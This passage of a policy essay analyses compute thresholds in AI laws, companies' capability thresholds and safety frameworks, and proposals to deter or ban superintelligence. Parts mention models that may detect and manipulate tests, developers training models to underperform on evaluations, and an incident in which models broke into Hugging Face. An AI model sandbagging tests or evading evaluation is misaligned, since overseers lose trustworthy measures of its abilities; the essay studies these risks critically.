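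Loss also falls when a company trains a larger model for longer, so this does not mean that efficiency is improving seven times as fast. A pseudonymous commentator, gw (2026), thinks in *gw's Shortform* that the jump mostly reflects catching up. In gw's view, OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power at once. This is plausible, and it would make the recent rate a poor guide to the next few years. But progress that arrives in bursts is harder for a regulator with a fixed threshold to plan for than a steady threefold gain each year.

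### Would a limit on loss work better?

OpenAI published the figures to support a proposal by its chief scientist. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should use loss as a shared measure for safety standards. They would agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and stay behind each one until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. A limit on loss would fix the problem in the table above, because it would cover a low-loss model even if training it took little compute.

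A limit on loss would also depend on how companies cut text into tokens, because loss is an average per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 800, but one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250. The first scores 0.80 and the second 0.64, so a rule against loss below 0.70 would stop only the second. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models much closer to any limit. Dividing total loss by the number of characters instead would remove most of this problem, provided that everyone used the same test text.

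The limit would also be as arbitrary as any other point on a smooth scale. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's measure, but does not know what they will be. OpenAI's models would have taken about eleven months to cross that range at their 2022 to 2025 pace, but would take about seven weeks at their pace since February 2026, which leaves companies little time to agree that a limit is near.

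Kaplan responded in December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, but he objected that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. In this later stage, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a good score. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic worried in its reply that a limit on pretraining would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

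### Gaining ability without crossing the line

Reinforcement learning has already produced large gains. According to Lorica, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but o3 had a capability score of 149 and GPT-4o had 127, largely because of reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, writes that pretraining loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from stages after pretraining.

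The California and New York laws account for this by counting reinforcement learning and fine-tuning towards the 10^26 threshold. They do not count the computing power used to run a model once it is in use. A model can often solve a problem in an hour that it could not solve in a minute, even though its training compute is the same. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that much recent progress on advanced tests had been possible only with models that were more expensive to run.

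Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates a speed-up in ability to a few months when developers began using more computing when running models, more reinforcement learning, and models that write out their reasoning. It is difficult to say how much each change contributed. One of the paper's four measures showed no speed-up, but that test allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, so models had less chance to benefit from extra work.

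A developer can also train a small model on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. The small model acquires some of the stronger one's ability with a fraction of the compute. New York's original bill, in the State Senate's text, counted any model distilled from one above the threshold as a frontier model. The law firm Alston & Bird describes a later version that covered distillation only if the compute cost more than $5 million. The 2026 amendment dropped the clause, which reopened what Altman would call a gap in the line.

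The last route is to modify somebody else's model, and the laws differ considerably on this. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, a company that modifies a model becomes responsible for the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the company cannot find out the original figure, it uses a third of the legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 for the most advanced class of models. In California and New York, a "frontier developer" is someone who has personally used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the 10^26 test.

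Suppose a start-up downloads a free model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and adds 8 × 10^25 of its own. In Europe it takes on the duties, because it has added more than one-third of the original model's training compute. On a plain reading of the American definitions it does not, because its own share is below 10^26. But if European regulators judge each modification separately, three companies in a row could each add 30 percent, and none would become responsible for a model that had changed a great deal. An early version of California's SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, took a middle course. It covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

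### Stopping just short

If developers were avoiding the thresholds, models would bunch just below them, at 9 × 10^24 or 9 × 10^25 operations. Public estimates are too few and too rough to reveal much bunching. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 operations for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, or 40 and 50 percent of the European threshold. Neither developer seems to have stopped just short of it. A developer avoiding the threshold could go much closer, because it counts its own operations and doesn't need the wide safety margin of a country testing bombs under the 150-kiloton limit. DeepSeek-R1 also came out in January 2025, seven months before the European duties began.

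The incentive to stop short of the threshold is probably weak. A company with $140 million to spend on a training run is unlikely to accept a worse model to avoid publishing a report. The incentive would be much stronger if crossing the threshold brought a ban.

### The number as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept nearly all of these criticisms. They see the threshold as an easy way to choose the few models that deserve a closer look, and rely on later tests and risk assessments to judge how dangerous those models are. A mistake at this stage is not very serious, because a harmless model above the line brings its developer some unnecessary paperwork, whereas a mistaken accusation over a nuclear test could damage relations between two superpowers.

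The EU law fits this defence best. Crossing 10^25 creates only a presumption that a model is capable enough to pose systemic risks, and the developer can contest that presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the line, based on factors such as test results, the number of users and the quality of the training data. That power partly deals with distillation and efficiency gains, if the Commission learns about the model in time. SB 53 contains no similar power. Legislators conceded in its text that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future, but they left that problem to later legislation.

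The defence depends on the second stage being sound, which seems to be its weakest point. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the EU and California rules call for risk assessments but largely leave the methods undefined, and that experts do not agree on which methods are best. If the assessments are poor, they may find little even when the filter selects the right models. Still, a regulator without a filter would have to examine thousands of models or rely on companies to volunteer, and both seem worse.

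### Does updating repair the line?

All three surviving laws provide for changes to their thresholds. The Commission can amend the European threshold without a new law. California's technology department must recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and a New York office will include any recommendations in its annual reports from 2028.

It is not obvious whether the threshold should rise or fall. SB 53 directs its reviewers to keep the definition aimed at models "at the frontier" of AI development. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, a threshold of 10^26 has to rise to 1.6 × 10^27 in two years to keep pace. But if the aim is to track a fixed level of danger, the threshold should fall to about 2.8 × 10^25 over the same period, with efficiency improving 1.9-fold a year. These results differ by a factor of almost sixty, so the reviewers will have to decide whether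 the law is about the leading companies or about dangerous models before they can correct the threshold.

Developers may also learn from frequent changes that the line will not hold, as Iran may have learned from the redrawn lines around its programme. New York offers mild evidence of this. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, nine months before the law was due to take effect. The amendment kept the 10^26 figure but replaced the compute-based definition of a large developer with a revenue test. Fewer companies now face the heavier duties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. A developer could reasonably conclude that the terms are negotiable.

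This matters little for a filter, since a developer gains almost nothing by expecting the threshold to rise. It would matter a lot for a ban, because a company that expected the limit to rise could buy the chips for a larger run and then press for the change. Governments could guard against this by publishing a schedule in advance, such as one that halves the threshold every year, so that everyone would know a scheduled change was not a concession. But they would have to agree on how fast efficiency improves, and small disagreements compound. After five years, a threshold divided by 1.9 each year would be about ten times as high as one divided by 3.

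A falling threshold would also eventually cover training runs that many universities and small companies can afford, and it could not undo the release of existing models. For these reasons, Scher and colleagues, who propose a treaty banning training runs above 10^24 operations, would also restrict research into better training methods.

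## Capability thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability that triggers extra safeguards, a halt or a government response. Unlike the compute thresholds in AI law, it still applies when better methods let a developer reach the same ability with less computing. AI companies have published such thresholds in voluntary safety frameworks since 2023. Each company enforces the limit on itself, because it sets the threshold, tests its own models and decides what to do about the results.

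In the original frameworks, a company promised to have certain safeguards in place or stop work if a model reached a stated ability. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of ability. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, while one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

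The table gives examples from OpenAI's framework, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework. A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.

| Company | Danger | Threshold | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons | Can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use potentially catastrophic weapons | None |
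| Anthropic | Automated research | Could "fully substitute" for all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | Cost within a factor of 5; pace doubled |
| OpenAI | Cyberattacks (Critical) | Can develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets | None |
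| OpenAI | Self-improvement (Critical) | One of two tests: a new generation of models arrives five times as fast, for several months | Pace multiplied by 5 |
| Google DeepMind | Automated research | Can do all the work of any Google team that is improving AI, at similar cost | None |

Most of these thresholds contain no number, but the abilities they describe grow gradually, so whoever interprets the test results has to choose the cutoff.

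Anthropic's "double" means as much progress in one year as the company would otherwise expect in two. If better methods and more computing power normally make training 9 times as effective each year, doubling the pace would make it 81 times (9 × 9) as effective in a year.

### Acting before the evidence is conclusive

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its third safety level, ASL-3, which includes filters to stop the model from helping with weapons and tighter security for the model. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed the weapons threshold, but it could not rule this out, although it had done so for earlier models. Two months later OpenAI similarly treated its ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology without definite evidence that the model could help a novice do severe harm.

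A more disruptive decision came in August 2026, when OpenAI concluded from tests of an unreleased model, Astra, that it could not rule out Critical ability in cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. Its new monitoring system needed roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach Critical and described stronger safeguards for its release.

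The slowdown is good evidence that a company will sometimes accept real losses to respect its own threshold, but the threshold was only one of the two reasons OpenAI gave. The other was a recent incident in which its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also had to choose many of the safeguards at short notice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out after the 2025 revision that the company had not yet specified how it would respond to a Critical model.

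When a company acts because it "cannot rule out" that its own model has crossed a threshold, it is being cautious. If it is wrong, it has only delayed a product and added safeguards it did not need. The Reagan administration applied the same principle to another country when it treated uncertainty about Soviet nuclear tests as grounds for an accusation.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

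In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its commitment to pause regardless of what other companies did. The new policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. The company argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

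Anthropic still makes a narrower promise. It will delay if it has, or will soon have, a model past its automated-research threshold and has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close. The delay will last until Anthropic can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. Anthropic also reserves the right to pause in other circumstances.

Anthropic concedes in the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it gave up its promise before anything had tested it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) had already raised a more general objection before the rewrite. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, they warned that standards can fall across the whole industry when companies measure risk relative to their competitors. Each company can truthfully argue that it adds little to the danger the others have already created.

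Anthropic is probably right that a long pause by one company would achieve little if the rest kept going, and it would have been misleading to keep a promise it no longer expected to honour. But the old promise also gave rivals some assurance that they could slow down at a dangerous point without Anthropic overtaking them, and the new one gives them much less. OpenAI showed in August that one company can stop some of its work without waiting for the others, but that pause lasted only a few weeks, while Anthropic's old policy might have required an open-ended halt.

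### Revisions as models come close

A company that controls both the threshold and the test can change the threshold when a model approaches it. Anthropic keeps a public log of revisions to its safety framework (Anthropic, 2026), which makes their timing easy to check.

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. The standard already said explicitly that it did not require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. A new footnote extended this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor, but it lowered the requirement shortly before the company had to meet it.

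On 10 February 2026 Anthropic stated that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating entry-level AI research. It added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required judgments that were "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it replaced its whole safety policy, and the current version has no threshold at that level. The change was less serious than it looks, because crossing the old threshold would have required Anthropic to set out the risks of misaligned models and how it had reduced them, and it had already begun publishing such reports.

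In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that "double" referred to the pace of AI progress, not the productivity of its researchers. This change could have made the threshold harder to reach, since doubling researchers' output does not necessarily double progress. But it probably made little difference at first, since as late as August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic did not believe AI had made its research twice as fast.

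Companies learn most about a threshold when a model gets near it, so even honest companies would make some revisions then. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting its framework now that its models are reaching levels it mostly defined in 2023. Stelling and colleagues point out that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has adapted its framework or weakened it. Even with a log, outsiders would have to take the stated reasons largely on trust.

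In November 2026 Anthropic declared a threshold met early. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which the company determined that it had met the automated-research threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both can be true, because the filing is about the company's rate of progress and the earlier judgment is about one model.

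The declaration did not require Anthropic to stop. The firmest consequence in its policy is an outside review, which the company must obtain if its risk report covers a model past the threshold and the public version omits important information. A company can more easily admit that it has crossed a line when the consequences are this limited.

### Why ability resists a single number

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that in October the company's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Any single score for research ability has to combine uneven results like these, and someone must decide how much each one counts.

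Suppose a framework sets its threshold at a weighted average of 50. Model A in the table has OpenAI's two scores. Model B is invented and scores 45 at monitoring and 54 at serving code.

| Weight on monitoring | Weight on serving code | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 70 percent | 41.2, below | 51.3, above |
| 50 percent | 50 percent | 52.0, above | 49.5, below |
| 70 percent | 30 percent | 62.8, above | 47.7, below |

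Model A crosses the threshold if monitoring counts for more than about 46 percent of the total. A company that set the weights after seeing the scores could therefore decide whether the model crosses it.

Averaging test scores is also the wrong method for some dangers. If one ability is enough to cause harm, such as finding flaws in software, the highest score matters, and averaging it with weaker scores hides the danger. Replacing an entire research staff requires every ability at once, so the lowest score matters more. But AI could double the speed of research while still failing at many tasks, because if it does half of a project in almost no time and people do the other half at their usual speed, the project takes about half as long. A cautious company would therefore act on its most alarming result instead of the average.

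METR offers a different single number, the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) estimates that the best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

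A model's measured time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. In August 2025, METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes at 50 percent success, but about 25 minutes at 80 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the longer estimate ran from about one hour to four and a half hours.

At the current pace, a factor of two takes 3.6 months. A company that acts when the top of such an interval reaches the threshold will act 3.6 months before its best estimate gets there, or 3.6 months after if it waits for the bottom. Acting on "we cannot rule it out" instead of "we have shown it" therefore means acting about seven months earlier.

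Anthropic's threshold for automated research raises the same difficulty. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities are advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range from about 1.3 to 3. Anthropic's threshold of 2 is near the middle of this range, so we can't tell from the estimate whether the company has crossed it. A threshold of 5, like OpenAI's, would be well above the range.

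A higher threshold is easier to judge in this case, but models reach it later. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI's test would first allow seven months of progress at five times the normal pace, or about three years' worth. The paper proposes a halt when METR's time horizon crosses two months, as judged by an independent body. If that means two working months, or about 330 hours, models with a 27-hour horizon need 3.6 more doublings, which would take until around the end of 2027 at the current pace. This line would be clearer than OpenAI's and outside OpenAI's control, but the measurement would be just as uncertain as those of other horizons, and companies would have a strong reason to influence it.

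### When the test gives the wrong answer

Developers normally want high scores, and training a model on material similar to a benchmark can raise its score more than its general ability. A threshold that triggers costly safeguards gives them a reason to want low scores instead. A company could train a model to fail a test's particular questions while leaving most of the underlying ability intact, or it could make little effort to find out what the model can do.

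Underestimates can also be accidental. In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low, but such omissions can matter. For example, a model that solves a problem in 10 percent of independent attempts has a 65 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten tries.

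The model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Weapons inspectors have to worry about hidden stocks and false declarations, but sampling uranium does not change its enrichment level. Anthropic's policy warns of AI that may "detect and manipulate testing", and its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

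Tests can also become too easy. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the same document, the company's best task-based tests of research ability have saturated. Once models score near the maximum, a test can no longer measure how far their ability exceeds what it covers.

### More measures, wider margins and outside judges

Using many measures makes a score harder to manipulate. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) assessed the model's research ability from 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic employee and a few tests that METR ran itself. It would be hard to train a model to look weak on all of these. But most of the evidence came from Anthropic, which also had the chance to edit METR's summary.

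A company can leave a margin of safety for error by triggering safeguards below the level of ability it fears. Anthropic's first policy included a margin meant to give warning before a sixfold increase in the scale of training. In 2024 the company admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that margin, and that its methods could not confidently predict abilities that far ahead. A margin stated in compute or ability also gives less warning as progress speeds up. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, stopping at half the dangerous level gives seven months' warning, but at the current pace it gives about half that.

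Outside reviewers can check whether a company's conclusions follow from its evidence. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. But they agreed mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and they found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". An argument from limited ability gets weaker with each new model. The reviewers worked only from the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

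METR had more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. The public cannot fully check this conclusion. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, because it might help other developers move faster.

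Reviewers also need something definite to judge a company against. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere lowest at 8, and the median was 18. A company that matched the best practice in the group on every criterion would have scored 54. No company reached 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without a measurable test. The study graded the frameworks as written before the 2026 rewrites, not how the companies behaved. Its totals are weighted averages, with the weakness described above, but the missing risk limits are a problem under any weighting.

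Vague wording also has legal advantages for companies. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count, under California's SB 53, as a company violating its own framework. A company that writes a precise threshold gives the state something to enforce, so the law may discourage precision.

OpenAI and Anthropic now both favour a broader duty to show that their work is safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), rejects a pause but calls for laws on risk assessment, audits and evaluators who work inside AI companies.

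Requiring a safety argument for every large training run would avoid disputes over whether a model had crossed a threshold, but someone would still have to decide whether the argument was good enough. Jackson and colleagues explain that methods from nuclear power and aerospace are hard to borrow because they work best when engineers can list in advance the ways a system might fail, which nobody can do for general-purpose AI. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer currently make the final judgment. The board and a separate trust must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on risks other companies are already taking.

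## Threats and treaties meant to stop superintelligence

AI companies set their own capability thresholds and can rewrite them. Some people want governments to set the limits instead, to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. One proposal relies on rival states threatening each other, and others rely on a treaty or a national law. All of them have to place a limit somewhere between today's models and superintelligence, and much of the argument is about how early that limit should come.

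### A threat to disrupt rival projects

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence alone. The rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the system, or get everyone killed if it lost control. Other states would therefore disrupt the project before it was finished, and a state that expected this would hold back. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. They think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers, but that governments need to maintain it by making clear what they would respond to and how severely.

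"Superintelligence Strategy" mainly aims to deter fully automated AI research, which it calls an "intelligence recursion". Its example is a hypothetical AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed and runs in 10,000 copies. Even if overall progress became only ten times as fast, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. The paper does not define a red line precisely, but Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, later gave the example of thousands of AIs doing such research. He expected a recursion to take months, long enough for other states to notice and respond.

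The proposal also contains the promise that a red line needs. States would try to spare data centres that only run consumer services, and once relations had improved they could jointly supervise a slow recursion and share its benefits. They would forbid only reaching superintelligence quickly and alone, which leaves more to interpret than a complete ban.

### The case against the line

The most detailed criticism of this line is *Refining MAIM* (2025) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work towards superintelligence altogether. MIRI argues that the speed-up researchers get from AI will "increase smoothly over time", so a state can advance in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. Developers would also find it hard to stay away from the line, because making a model better at programming probably makes it better at AI research too, even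 if nobody intends that. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney make the same point by contrasting AI progress with nuclear war, where an incoming strike is unmistakable.

MIRI also thinks the line comes too late. A company that already uses AI to write its software could switch to full automation quickly, and might gain a decisive advantage soon afterwards. A 90 percent limit on Iran's enrichment would have had a similar problem, because Iran could have done nearly all the work without crossing it. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which outsiders can observe more easily.

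Jason Ross Arnold doubts that rivals could see the crossing at all. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he gives four reasons:

- Spies can count chips and data centres, but better methods may matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that had taken much less hardware than they expected.
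- A breakthrough could come faster than intelligence agencies can confirm it.
- Many laboratories would need watching at once, some of them spread over several sites.
- Spying to monitor a rival looks much like spying to steal its work, so it raises tension by itself.

Poor intelligence could lead a state to attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Even fairly good intelligence would produce many false alarms if real recursions were rare. Suppose one large project in ten is a recursion, and spies recognise 80 percent of these but misread 10 percent of the harmless projects. Just over half of their alarms would then be false. A false alarm could start a war, which is far worse than the diplomatic quarrel caused by a false accusation over a nuclear test.

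Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of disruption to give states the leverage to demand them. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat but gets them only if the threat already works.

### Ambiguity, dialogue and early warnings

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the line is usable. They argue that disruption would clearly be warranted if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were designing the next generation of AI on their own. In most projections, a recursion takes months or years to reach superintelligence, which leaves time to act. If acting at this line turned out to be too late, the inspections set up for it could support an earlier one. They also see poor visibility as a danger in any race to superintelligence, with or without their proposal.

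Hendrycks and Khoja's more important argument is that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and rivals seem reluctant to test the threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja also point out that laws use vague words such as "reasonable". States could begin with a vague line and clarify it in continuing talks. If talks failed, the rival would learn from early, limited escalations that it had gone too far, as in other schemes of graduated response.

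The cyberattack example supports them less than it seems to, because both sides would notice a countrywide blackout on the day it happened, even if they had never agreed how large a blackout was too large. If research becomes slightly more automated each month, there is no particular day on which both sides would notice the change.

Small escalations are also hard to read as warnings, because disrupting a rival's project helps the disrupter win the race. The rival may conclude that it would be disrupted whatever it did, so it has no reason to hold back. MIRI describes war games in which the American and Chinese sides commonly interfered with each other's AI projects in secret, and both continued more slowly. The sample is small, as MIRI admits, but it suggests that both sides may come to treat limited disruption as a routine setback rather than a signal to stop.

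Another weakness is that the penalty is small. Researchers at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival disables. Suppose success is worth 100 to a state and an attempt costs it 10. Unless the attempt carries some further danger, such as war, disruption has to succeed more than 90 percent of the time to make it not worth trying. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would be useful even against a state determined to go on, because that state would have to spend heavily on protection, might choose less risky methods, and would reveal its intentions by ignoring the warnings.

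### How automated is AI research now?

When this exchange took place in 2025, automated research was mostly a forecast. OpenAI has since estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The figure was 23 percent in March. Completing 46 percent is clearly not full automation, but it is hard to say what percentage would be. The tasks are also short, and staff choose which ones to assign, so the figure could stall or fall as staff assign harder ones.

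"Fully" automated sounds more salient than any percentage, since it means that no human researchers are left. It is a kind of zero, but it lies at the far end of the scale, beyond much of the danger. Just as automating half of a project can double its speed, automating a share s of all research can multiply the pace by as much as

1/(1 − s)

| Share of the work done by AI | Speed-up | Time for a decade's progress |
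|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2 | 5 years |
| 75 percent | 4 | 2.5 years |
| 90 percent | 10 | 1 year |
| 95 percent | 20 | 6 months |

These speed-ups are upper limits, because experiments need computing time even when AI does the research. But they show that the tenfold pace Hendrycks and colleagues warn about could arrive while people still did a tenth of the work. A company could also keep one person to approve each new model and truthfully say that its research was not fully autonomous. South Korea's red line against a "completed" missile similarly left North Korea room to make progress without technically crossing it.

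Even the companies find it hard to judge whether the line has been crossed, as Anthropic did in November 2026. A foreign intelligence agency would have to judge this with much less information. It could use the figures OpenAI publishes, which Arnold might not have expected, but companies would probably stop publishing such figures if a high number could provoke an attack.

So far the evidence favours MIRI on the red line. Automation is rising by degrees, and the clear case that Hendrycks and Khoja describe lies at the end of the process. Their broader claim, that threats with no exact definition may still deter states, is harder to test. In 2025 MIRI asked why states were not yet visibly making such threats over AI, apart from export controls.

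### What AI researchers think of red lines

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they disagreed about whether red lines were a good response.

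Even supporters of red lines saw problems with them. One forecasting researcher said that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less closely it matches the danger it is meant to prevent. A score on a particular test is easy to check but is weak evidence of an intelligence explosion, while "autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger but is hard to measure. Other interviewees expected verification to be a "nightmare", or thought it would take unjustifiable surveillance. They also worried that a line would be drawn so early that it blocked useful work, or too late to be useful. A former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

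Almost all the interviewees favoured more transparency, and five clearly preferred it to fixed thresholds. They suggested compulsory reports on how far companies had automated their research, and more outside knowledge of the models companies keep for themselves. Such knowledge matters for any red line because half of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep their best research models internal. But transparency alone does not settle what a government should do when the reports become alarming.

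The study is better evidence of why people hold their views than of how many hold them. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, of whom 25 took part, and they found ten of the 25 through referrals and professional contacts. Some participants worked for companies that a red line would restrict. After the interviews, OpenAI published its figures, which may have changed some minds.

### A treaty with an early limit

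In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a draft treaty that takes the early approach MIRI recommends. It would forbid superintelligence and limit the computing that leads towards it. The United States and China would run the treaty through a council in which each has a veto.

| Activity | Level | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
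| Training a model | 10^22 to 10^24 | Advance report, approved methods only, consent of American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training a model | Above 10^24 | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10^23 | Forbidden |
| Keeping AI chips together | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s | Only in declared, monitored sites |

The H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Countries would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into declared sites. They would then update their registers at least every 90 days, and would also give two weeks' notice before moving chips. The drafters chose 16 to fit the other limits. A cluster of that size needs about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so reaching the forbidden level in secret would be impractical on a cluster below the chip limit.

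Better training methods would undo this. If the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, the secret cluster could match today's 10^24 model in about eight months after one year of progress, and in under three months after two. The draft therefore also bans research into such methods, which is probably its most contentious provision.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit ability directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They also don't know how much training would make a model dangerous, so they prefer to stop well short of that point. With an early limit, governments would only have to control training, whereas once a dangerous model exists, they would have to control everyone who might run a copy. And with each year of delay, more chips spread around the world and governments have more time to build secret sites.

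The limit is low enough that between 50 and 100 models already exceeded it in mid-2025. The drafters cite the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests as a precedent for a numerical cap, but that limit barely constrained the American weapons programme. Their other precedent, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, is better because it made the great powers scrap dozens of large warships.

Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses, and the numbers are as arbitrary as any others. The limit of 10^24 operations is meant to leave a margin, so going slightly over it would not by itself be a disaster. A bigger weakness is that a country could use up that margin quickly. On the proposal's own assumptions, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in less than three hours and 10^26 in about 12 days. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, by contrast, aimed for a year's warning. Inspectors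 on site might notice at once, but other governments would have little time to respond. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying the chips could extend the warning to a decade or more, but their proposal keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing AI.

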